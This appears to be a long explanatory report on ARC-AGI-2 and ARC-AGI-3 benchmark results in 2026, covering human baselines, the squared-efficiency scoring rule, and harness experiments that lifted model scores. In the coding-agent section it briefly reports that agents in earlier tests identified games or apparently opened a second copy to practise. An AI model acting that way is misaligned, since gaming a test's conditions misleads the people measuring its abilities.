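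The critic wanted to know how a typical person would do alone, which is the fairer comparison with a single model. A chart in the *ARC-AGI-2* paper suggests that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's launch announcement said that nine or ten people had tried each puzzle, which gives a success rate of about 53% if nine people tried it.

That number of attempts may be too high. The paper records 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about seven per grid, excluding views of five seconds or less. With seven attempts per puzzle, 4.8 solutions would give an average of 69%. These totals include puzzles that ARC Prize later discarded, so the number for the semi-private set may differ. The paper reports that participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The critic suspects that easier training puzzles raised the 75%. Vahdati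 and colleagues cite another average, 60%.

All these averages may also understate what people can do when they try hard. Participants had a fixed session and earned $5 per solution, so a sensible one would skip a difficult puzzle and look for an easier one. In 2024, Chollet estimated that a smart person would score over 95%. ARC-AGI-1 scores had a similar spread. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, while online workers in a New York University study averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

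Models overtook the typical participant on ARC-AGI-2 between December 2025 and February 2026, depending on which average is used. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February. No model has yet matched the 100%. The critic had also suggested that some puzzles might have several equally valid answers, and predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is evidence against there being many such puzzles, since two attempts would often miss the intended answer if three or more were equally good. However, a model that had learned the designers' habits could pick the intended answer more often, just as a test-taker can sometimes work out what the writer of a faulty GPQA question meant.

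### Practice with the format

Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's colour code even though its prompt never mentioned it, which is evidence that models had become familiar with the format. If the model had picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of naming the right colours for both the numbers 3 and 6.

Familiarity matters because practice can replace adaptation during the test. A system that adapts proposes a rule for an unfamiliar puzzle, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it until it fits. But developers can do much of that work beforehand by generating a huge number of puzzles from operations such as moving, counting and recolouring, and training a model on the solutions. Suppose a private puzzle then requires recolouring shapes by their number of holes and dropping them to the bottom of the grid. The combination may be new, but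 a model that has practised both operations thousands of times needs much less search to find it. In Chollet's ratio, the model's experience has grown and the difficulty of generalising has shrunk, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if the practice puzzles are similar enough. Chollet and colleagues believe it happened with both benchmarks, but they can't measure how much it raised the scores.

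Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours on one graphics processor. It had no general knowledge of the world, yet it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, nearly the same percentage as the o3 preview's cheaper run on the semi-private set. The public puzzles are probably easier than the hidden ones, but the result still makes a high ARC-AGI-1 score alone weak evidence of general reasoning. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

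None of this proves that practice accounts for most of frontier models' scores. Public ARC puzzles, and the code and papers about them, have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour convention from ordinary web pages without any special training. Knowing the colours also doesn't help much with finding a puzzle's rule. Vahdati and colleagues point out that the winners of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples, and conclude that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge. But NVARC's winning entry also used test-time training, so we can't tell from its 24% score how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare their scores.

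Another approach is to check what a model has learned from a puzzle it solves. A correct grid may come from the designer's rule or from a shortcut that happens to give the same answer. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can also use the rule they inferred in closely related problems. ARC Prize instead changed the format for ARC-AGI-3, replacing the grids and demonstrations with games that players have to explore for themselves. Models had had far less chance to practise on such games.

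## ARC-AGI-3: the games, the scoring rule and the human baseline

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Players gather evidence by making moves in its games, and their score depends on how many moves they need. Much of the dispute over the launch scores was about this scoring rule and the human results it is based on.

### The games

Each of the 135 games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions are no advantage. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to find out what the controls do, guess what would count as winning and plan how to get there.

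ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three of the games, which have four-character codes because real names might give hints. In ls20, the player crosses a map to bring a symbol to a matching object and has to transform it along the way. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach set heights. The first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about 50.

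The 25 public games have between six and ten levels each, 183 in all. Every game opens with an easy tutorial level. Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. Later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones, and players must finish each level to reach the next.

Gregory Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the organization hired eleven game developers to build the collection. The developers could rely only on the kind of basic knowledge that Chollet had allowed in his earlier puzzles, such as how objects collide or whether one shape is inside another. They could not use letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half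 as long as two separate solutions combined. This test recalls Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is also based on program length.

The official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which are harder for both people and models than the 25 public games and use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize designed them this way so that developers could not prepare for the official test by practising on the public games. However, it has released detailed human results only for the public games, so the best human data come from the easier set.

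### Conditions for models at launch

ARC Prize gave every model the same five-sentence prompt, explaining that the model was playing a game and should try to win, that it should reply with its next move, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize supplied no tools, so a model could write a program to analyse the grid only if its maker had built that ability into the service it sold.

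Kamradt told Push to Talk that a company could put whatever it liked behind its API, the interface through which customers use a model, provided that it offered the same thing to all its customers and hadn't designed it for this benchmark. ARC Prize would add no clever prompt or harness of its own, because either might contain a person's understanding of the games.

According to ARC Prize, people and models received identical information, including the same prompt and list of available moves, and neither was told that the games came from ARC Prize. But, as with the earlier ARC puzzles, only people saw the grids as pictures.

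ARC Prize also stopped a model once it had used five times as many moves as a human on any level, because testing one model on the full set could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Chollet said in an online discussion that this made almost no difference to the scores, since a model that slow would earn very little anyway. Taking five times the human number of moves does earn only 4% on that level, but a model stopped on the first level also couldn't play the later ones, which count for more. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the cut-off could lower scores somewhat.

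### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It counts only moves that a player submits to the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes. Under the rule in force since April 2026, the score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model used. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

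game score = (1 × score₁ + 2 × score₂ + … + *n* × scoreₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

A model's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes. In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that finishes the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it is. The final score is the average across all games.

Suppose a model clears only the first two levels of a five-level game. It uses 20 moves on level 1, where the human baseline is 10, and 60 moves on level 2, where the baseline is 20. The table shows how four possible rules would score this performance.

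| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 2/5 | 40% |
| Levels weighted by their number | (1 + 2)/15 | 20% |
| Weighted, with linear efficiency | (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3)/15 | 7.8% |
| RHAE | (1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/9)/15 | 3.1% |

The weighting, the penalty for extra moves and the squaring of that penalty each cut the score by at least half. All four percentages are accurate, but a reader who saw only the last would probably not guess that the model had finished two of five levels.

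ARC Prize's August 2025 preview described a score based on move efficiency but did not mention squaring or weights. According to its release notes, ARC Prize added both to the official scoring software on 9 March 2026, 16 days before the launch.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defends squaring on the grounds that a linear rule would give 50% to a model that used twice as many moves as a person, making it hard to tell nearly human play from much worse play. Squaring does help separate models that are already close to the baseline. A model that improves from 1.25 times the baseline to matching it gains 20 points on a level under a linear rule and 36 under the squared one. Squaring has the opposite effect for models that use more than twice the baseline number of moves. Improving from five times the baseline to four times adds 5 points under a linear rule but only about 2 under the squared one. The squared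 rule was therefore least sensitive where the models of early 2026 were likely to be.

Squaring can also change which of two models scores higher. In a five-level game, one model might clear the first level in the baseline number of actions and then get stuck, while another clears three levels but takes four times the baseline number on each. The second model would lead by 10% to 6.7% without squaring, but under RHAE the first leads by 6.7% to 2.5%. Whether a few quick successes should count for more than several slow ones depends on the test's purpose, and ARC Prize wanted to penalise trial and error.

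### Where the cap applies

The launch version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the level score as min(1.0, *h*/*a*)², which caps the ratio before squaring it. Capping after squaring would give the same score, because 1 squared is 1. The order began to matter when ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15. Capping the ratio before squaring would allow a level score of up to 1.15², or about 1.32, but ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio and then limits the result to 1.15.

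The documentation matches the software. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper about an AI system that plays the games, recalculated 1,296 level scores from five other systems' public scorecards and reproduced all of them by squaring first and capping afterwards. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) also put the cap after the square. A model therefore reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, whereas it would need 13% fewer if the cap came first.

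Because the cap on a level's score is above 100%, a model can get a perfect score without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has said that a score of 100% means the model matched or beat the baseline on all of them. A model that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 0.70 on the last one, so it could use almost 20% more moves than the baseline there and still get 100% for the game. A perfect total score still shows that the model finished every level of every game, and that its weighted average in each game was at least as good as the baseline.

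### What "humans score 100%" means

In ARC Prize's launch announcement, the 0.26% for frontier AI is a RHAE score, while the 100% for humans means only that untrained people had finished every game. The Decoder warned readers that the two figures are on different scales.

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. By the time of the launch paper, 486 people had made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people finished every level, and about ten people tried each game that went into the benchmark.

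The games that passed this test vary widely in difficulty. In the public set, all 10 people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. According to ARC Prize's table of results, players finished the game in 145 of 342 recorded plays, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of those plays, and giving every game equal weight raises the average to 45%.

Many of the people who failed came close. In bp35, the ten best players all cleared at least six of the nine levels. RHAE gives credit for partial progress, so it is better than the share of games finished for comparing people with models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

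OpenAI had an interest in showing that people score well below 100%, but ARC Prize's table makes the estimate plausible. For the five public games with exactly ten plays, the table lists how far every player got. Those players completed an average of 67% of the levels, weighted by level number. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so their average score was at most 67%, and lower if they played slowly.

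The 48% could still understate or overstate what people can do. It could be too low because some players gave up early. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had 20, and as in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the payment of $5 per success gave players a reason to abandon hard games. It could be too high because ARC Prize excluded participants who rushed through the games with little effort and didn't count attempts of 30 moves or fewer. The average tester would probably also score lower on the semi-private games, because they are harder.

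The launch announcement therefore exaggerated the gap between a typical person and a frontier model, but the gap was still large. Even if the average tester scored only 20% on the semi-private games, that would be more than 50 times the best model's score at launch.

### The dispute over scoring

As soon as ARC Prize published the scoring rule, critics objected to it, and most of all to the human baseline, which at launch was the second-best of about ten players on each level. One critic assumed that a typical person would clear 60% of the levels and use 1.5 times as many moves as the baseline, which would give a score of about 27%. The 60% was a guess based on how many people finished a typical game, but the critic was right that a model could equal an ordinary player and still appear to be far behind.

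Chollet replied that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks use experts with doctorates. He added that the second-best player was still much slower than someone who already knew the game, and he expected most of the people in the discussion to do better. He also called the formula fairly standard because it follows Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure that compares the shortest route to a destination with the route a robot took. However, critics most disliked the squaring of the ratio, which the robotics measure does not do.

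His reply showed that people without special skills could reach the baseline, but not that a typical person would, and ARC Prize's headline didn't distinguish between the two. Several people in the same discussion thought a demanding baseline was right for a test of general intelligence, since a model that only matches the average person would convince few sceptics. That is a reasonable argument for a demanding baseline, but it doesn't justify labelling the baseline "humans".

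The other main objection was that ARC Prize had denied models the tools they would normally have. The Decoder reported that Chollet answered on X that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task independently. He argued that if ordinary people needed no special instructions for these games, such a system shouldn't need them either.

ARC Prize supported this position by testing a Duke University harness that let a model run code to search its record of earlier moves. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness on a version of one public game and 0% without it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. Some people online mistook the 97.1% for a score on the whole benchmark and concluded that models had already solved it. ARC Prize took the difference between the two games as evidence that a harness built around known games doesn't carry over to others. The results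 do illustrate that, but they also show, as critics had argued, that a model's score could depend almost entirely on its harness.

### The April 2026 revision

The switch from the second-best player to the median took effect on 14 April, three weeks after the launch, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize raised the cap on level scores at the same time. It had noticed that someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level. The higher cap lets high scores on other levels make up for a poor one.

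The median covers only players who completed the level, and with an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two. On the last level of r11l, which ten people completed, the baseline moved from second place to sixth, but on the last level of bp35, which two people completed, it stayed at second. The revision made it easier to score well on levels that most people can finish, but changed little or nothing on the hardest ones. In five of the 25 public games, three or fewer people reached the end, so the baseline did not move on the last level, which has the most weight.

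ARC Prize estimated that the changes would raise scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models. That is negligible for a person who scores 48%, but it is more than any frontier model's launch score.

On the same day, ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. A score from before 14 April may therefore differ from a later one because of the system's ability, the version of the games or the scoring method, as *Workspace Optimization* points out. For this reason, *OPINE-World* leaves two earlier systems out of its main comparison.

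### Ranking models near zero

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.6 by 0.37% to 0.25%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 came last at 0.00%. In the revised paper, Opus leads Gemini by 0.50% to 0.40%.

These differences are tiny. The total is an average over 55 games, so Gemini's launch lead of 0.12 points over Opus equals 6.6% of the credit for a single game. Clearing level 2 of a six-level game at the human baseline earns 9.5% of that game's credit, so one lucky level could have reversed the order. Opus's later lead of 0.10 points is worth slightly more than the first level of a six-level game.

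The new baseline alone could have reversed the order if the two models had cleared different levels. A level score depends on the square of the baseline, so raising the baseline from 10 moves to 14 almost doubles a model's score for the same play. Opus's score doubled, while Gemini's rose by less than a tenth. New runs could also have caused the change. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because ARC Prize publishes only total scores for the semi-private games, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* entry in a Stanford University collection of benchmark data.

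The squared penalty cannot by itself explain why the models' launch scores were so much lower than the average tester's. If the cut-off used the same baseline as the score, a model that completed a level used at most five times the baseline number of moves. Its score for that level would then have been at most five times as high under a linear rule, and at most 25 times as high with no penalty for extra moves. Gemini's 0.37% could therefore have been no higher than about 1.9% under the linear rule, or 9.3% with no penalty. Without the cut-off, the models might have gone further in some games.

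### How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

The scoring rule has a large effect on how scores rise over time. Suppose a company releases five versions of a model, each of which clears one more level of a five-level game than the last. The first version needs five times as many moves as the human baseline on each level it clears, the second needs four times as many, and so on until the fifth matches the baseline.

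| Levels cleared | Moves relative to baseline | Share of levels | Score with linear efficiency | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | 20% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4× | 40% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3× | 60% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 2× | 80% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1× | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third version clears most of the levels but scores below 5% under RHAE. The fourth clears only one more level and halves the number of moves, but scores 83 points higher. Someone who followed only the RHAE score would see almost no progress over three releases and then a large jump. The linear score also rises late, because of the level weights and the efficiency penalty, and squaring makes the rise steeper.

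Researchers had argued about a similar effect a few years earlier. In 2022, several groups reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is correct. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, many sudden improvements became gradual.

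Others replied that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump is real for anyone who needs the answer. Both sides had a point, and both points apply to ARC-AGI-3. A company that needs a model to handle unfamiliar software efficiently might reasonably ignore one that takes three times as many steps as a person. Someone forecasting when models will be good enough would still want to know that the figure had fallen from five times to three.

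Nonlinear scoring can hide progress, but a score of 0.3% could also mean that a model has stopped improving. To tell which, a forecaster needs the raw counts of levels completed and moves made by each model. These counts are also useful at the top of the scale, where the game cap can give two runs the same score even though one needed far fewer moves. *VISTA* reports total moves alongside RHAE for that reason.

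At launch, one critic of the scoring rule predicted that its heavy weighting of later levels would produce a late surge in scores. The critic expected models to become able to learn continually within "a year or so", and ARC Prize to claim that its benchmark had detected the breakthrough. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, told Push to Talk that only a completely new kind of AI system would solve the games, and that a large company would not solve them by spending more money and computing power. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one of ARC Prize's two harnesses. The rise was as steep as the critic had predicted and came sooner.

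## Why frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026

The penalty for extra moves lowered the launch scores, but it doesn't explain why the models finished so few levels. ARC Prize blamed the way the models reasoned, while other researchers blamed the format in which the models received the games. In later experiments, models from the same spring solved many of the public games when they could write code and search their earlier moves.

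### What 160 replays showed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examines 160 replays of public games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each replay showed the model's moves alongside its written reasoning. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for every public game and had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with it. ARC Prize then looked for patterns across games and models, and a person checked the findings.

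In the most common failure, a model recognized what a move did but didn't work out how it could help. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. In ls20, the game of matching a symbol to a target, GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It may have mistaken a long bar near the edge of the screen for the paddle, but the bar shows how many moves are left. GPT-5.5 spent its moves testing the wrong theory and also scored 0%.

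In other games, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, compared with a human baseline of about 28, inferred from its score for the game. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them. By then Opus had a theory that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

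A model could score poorly even after working out a correct rule. Opus understood by move 4 that movement in ar25 is mirrored, yet its score of 0.15% implies that it used more than four times the baseline number of moves on the first level. On the second level, it discovered at move 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize concluded that the two models failed differently. Opus settled quickly on one theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 mentioned many theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% came from the standard test, where it did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize took its traces from a separate "analysis mode" meant to draw out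 how the model interpreted a game and what it might try next. Such a setup could make any model list more ideas, so the contrast between the two models is less certain than the individual cases.

The replays are good evidence of what the models got wrong, but they can't show what would have prevented the mistakes. ARC Prize did not report how often each failure occurred or whether people who won had started with similar false theories.

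### Was the text format to blame?

People saw each screen as a coloured picture, while models received it as 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize intended the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, from November 2026, argues that perception was the main obstacle.

Its most striking evidence comes from the first level of ls20. Given the raw numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 200 to 300 moves and never finished. It needed 12 to 24 moves with an image, 12 with an added description of the layout, and 6 when it could also run code. The human baseline is about 10. These results come from a single trial on one introductory level, and it is unclear why a single trial produced ranges for two of the formats. A difference this large is unlikely to be pure luck, but it is weak evidence about the other games or later levels.

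A second test used a harder level of ls20. Gemini ran out of moves when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 moves after the experimenter told it what the objects were and how they worked. This shows that Gemini could plan once it knew the rules. The paper takes this as proof that the model had failed only to perceive, but the experimenter had also given away the rules, which ARC-AGI-3 players are supposed to discover for themselves.

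Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In the paper, "perceptual misinduction" means a wrong belief about what an object is or does, which would cover most of the mistakes in ARC Prize's replays. A player can't always correct such a belief by studying the screen more closely. For example, the reliable way to find out which object the player controls is to press a key and see what moves. The paper's own image-processing program reproduced every screen exactly in 23 games, but it correctly identified the controlled object in only six of the 14 games that use a keyboard.

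In *VISTA*, a much larger test of the format, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, on all 25 public games. They started with ARC Prize's own setup and changed it one step at a time.

| Setup (each row adds to the one above) | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's setup with text grids | 13.3 |
| Images instead of text | 47.3 |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7 |
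| One continuous conversation | 65.8 |
| Notes that the model keeps and revises | 70.1 |
| Access to every earlier image, with zoom | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0 |

Images alone raised the score by 34 points, so the text format hurt this model in ARC Prize's setup. But when the researchers put text grids back into the complete harness, the score stayed about the same. The gain from each change therefore depends on what other help the model already has. For example, a model that can go back to earlier screens and check details may be able to correct what it misreads in a text grid. The spring models may also have gained less from images than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

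### What the Duke harness result supports

At launch, ARC Prize rejected the explanation that the text format caused the low scores, citing tests with a Duke University harness. With the harness's code tools, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper infers from these results that the text format was not holding models back, and that harnesses built around known games don't work on unfamiliar ones.

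The tr87 result proves that a model could win a game from text, but the text format may still have hurt models in the official test, where ARC Prize gave them no tools. A model with Python can use a program to find the objects on the screen, while a model without it has to pick them out of thousands of numbers. The *VISTA* results fit this explanation, since the format mattered a great deal in the plain setup and hardly at all in the complete one.

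The conclusion about unfamiliar games is even weaker. The researchers ARC Prize hired had built their harnesses using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the others. Both tr87 and bp35 were therefore new to the harness, and it succeeded on one of them, scoring 97.1% on tr87. It may have failed on bp35 simply because that game is hard. Two games are too few to show how well a harness transfers to new ones.

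The Duke team later tested a similar idea on all 25 public games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an ordinary coding agent a complete log of moves and screens that it could search with code. With this setup, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%, although it still received every screen as text. Its official score on the harder semi-private games had been 0.50%.

Their experiments with GPT-5.5 show why the log helped. With a full set of tools, the model averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. When it had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 38.3%. The log therefore helped little until the model could analyse it with code. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The log made little difference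 in cd82, where the current screen shows most of what a player needs to know.

Results also varied a lot between runs. Counting only GPT-5.5's best of five attempts at each game raised its score from 41.2% to 60.1%. The model could evidently solve some games that it often failed, so one failed replay is weak evidence that it couldn't solve a game.

### Coding agents with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

If the models' main problem was forming and keeping false theories, it might help to make them write their theories down and test them. In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reported an experiment on this idea. It compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, all of which could run code:

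- The text version kept a written description of how the game worked.
- The simulator version also had to maintain a program that imitated the game.
- The simplification version received regular prompts to replace special cases in that program with general rules.
- The verification version also received tools for replaying its past moves through the program and comparing the predicted screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

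Each version played the 25 public games once with each model at each of two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web access because agents in earlier tests had found ways to identify a game or, apparently, to open a second copy for practice.

| Model and effort | Text (%) | Simulator (%) | Simplification (%) | Verification (%) |
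|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The choice of model had the largest effect. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by about 24 points, and extra reasoning effort raised it by about 14. The verification version scored 7 points higher than the text version on average but used roughly two to three times as many tokens. Requiring a simulator without the other measures helped in only one of the four settings.

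Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.76% on the game r11l, although it had scored 100% there with the weaker GPT-5.4. That one failure lowered its overall average by almost 4 points, which is more than its lead over the text version in that setting. The verification version came first in all four settings, but Rodionov added the replay checks and the ready-made program templates together, so either or both could explain its advantage.

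GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC Prize's official test and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, but GPT-5.5 scored 24 points higher when the models were run in the coding agents. The official scores were so close to zero that they barely reflected how much more GPT-5.5 could do with ordinary tools.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text version finished all 183 public levels, scoring 96.0% and using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. A strong enough model could apparently decide for itself when to write a program and when to check a theory.

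### Schema: testing a theory before and during play

The most detailed evidence on false theories comes from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on a harness that was already public in July. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and a move. The harness tests the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence without using moves in the real game. When it plays the sequence, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

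GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's basic harness, 62.3% as an ordinary Codex agent and 96.7% in Schema. General coding tools, persistent notes and a longer working history therefore added 49 percentage points, and Schema's own design added another 34. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% in Claude Code and 86.1% in Schema.

Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the design and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full version scored 72.9%. Without the check after each move, the score fell to 52.4%, the largest drop. It fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of in a program, to 59.2% without the search for plans, and to 62.3% without the replay of past moves. Each of the ten games is worth 10 points, so the order of the last three results is uncertain.

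A run on the second level of ls20 shows why checking each move matters. The player has limited energy and can refill it at yellow stations, each of which works only once. The model without the check submitted 43 moves at once, in a plan that relied on reusing a station. The first move showed that this was impossible, because the station vanished as the player left it. The other 42 moves were played anyway, and the player returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. The full version of Schema would have stopped after the first move.

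Replaying recorded moves also catches program changes that contradict earlier evidence. In ar25, a model without the replay changed its program to explain one confusing screen on the third level. The new program correctly predicted only one of 16 recorded moves from the first level, while the old one had predicted all 16. The replay would have exposed these errors immediately.

In Schema's ablations, the program accounted for 14 points, while Rodionov found little benefit from requiring a simulator. Differences in setup may help explain these results. Rodionov's text version could still write temporary programs at any point, and the simulator version had no ready-made tools for testing its simulator. Zeng and colleagues also used a different model and harder games. Both studies found that models did better when they could check a theory against the record.

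In Schema, Opus 4.8 scored 100% on all five games that ARC Prize had used as examples of failure. Opus 4.8 was newer than the models in ARC Prize's replays, but GPT-5.4 was older than any of these models and also did well in Rodionov's text version. It scored 100% on cd82 at extra-high effort and on ar25 at both effort settings. The mistakes ARC Prize identified were real, but the models of that spring could avoid many of them if they had code and a usable record of the game. ARC Prize could reply that people needed neither, and that its test was meant to show what a model can do without them.

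It is uncertain how far this explains the official scores, because all these experiments used the public games. Those games are easier, but not by enough to account for the whole difference. In the basic harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The harness designers could also study the public games, and some of the models came out after the games did, so they could have memorised solutions. Zeng and colleagues list training cut-offs before the March launch for all the models they ran on these games, which makes memorisation less likely in their experiments. Good results on the public games can still fail to carry over to hidden ones. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, built on an open model, scored 63.5% in a public run. Its best score on the hidden competition games was 16.53%, with a limit of nine hours on one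 graphics processor.

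## How ARC-AGI-3 scores reached 100% by November 2026

The table shows the main steps from GPT-5.5's near-zero score on the semi-private games in spring 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in November. Scores from before September, when ARC Prize named its two harnesses, come from what it now calls the Standard harness. The 70.3% is from Faisal, and the rest are from ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
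|---|---|---|---|
| By May | GPT-5.5 | Standard, original prompt | 0.43 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, revised prompt | 1.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100.0 |

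Some of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% may come from a change of prompt. ARC Prize's thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) reported that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move. Since only visible replies carried over, these models started each turn without notes. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but it did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000.

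Other companies' models had written out their thinking from the start, so the change probably matters less for Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 cleared the first level of ar25 in 24 moves, while Opus 4.7 had taken 136. Because the scoring rule squares the ratio of moves, this difference can earn up to 32 times as much credit for the level. Opus 4.8 still got stuck on wrong theories, but later in the game. In dc22 it cleared three levels, then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

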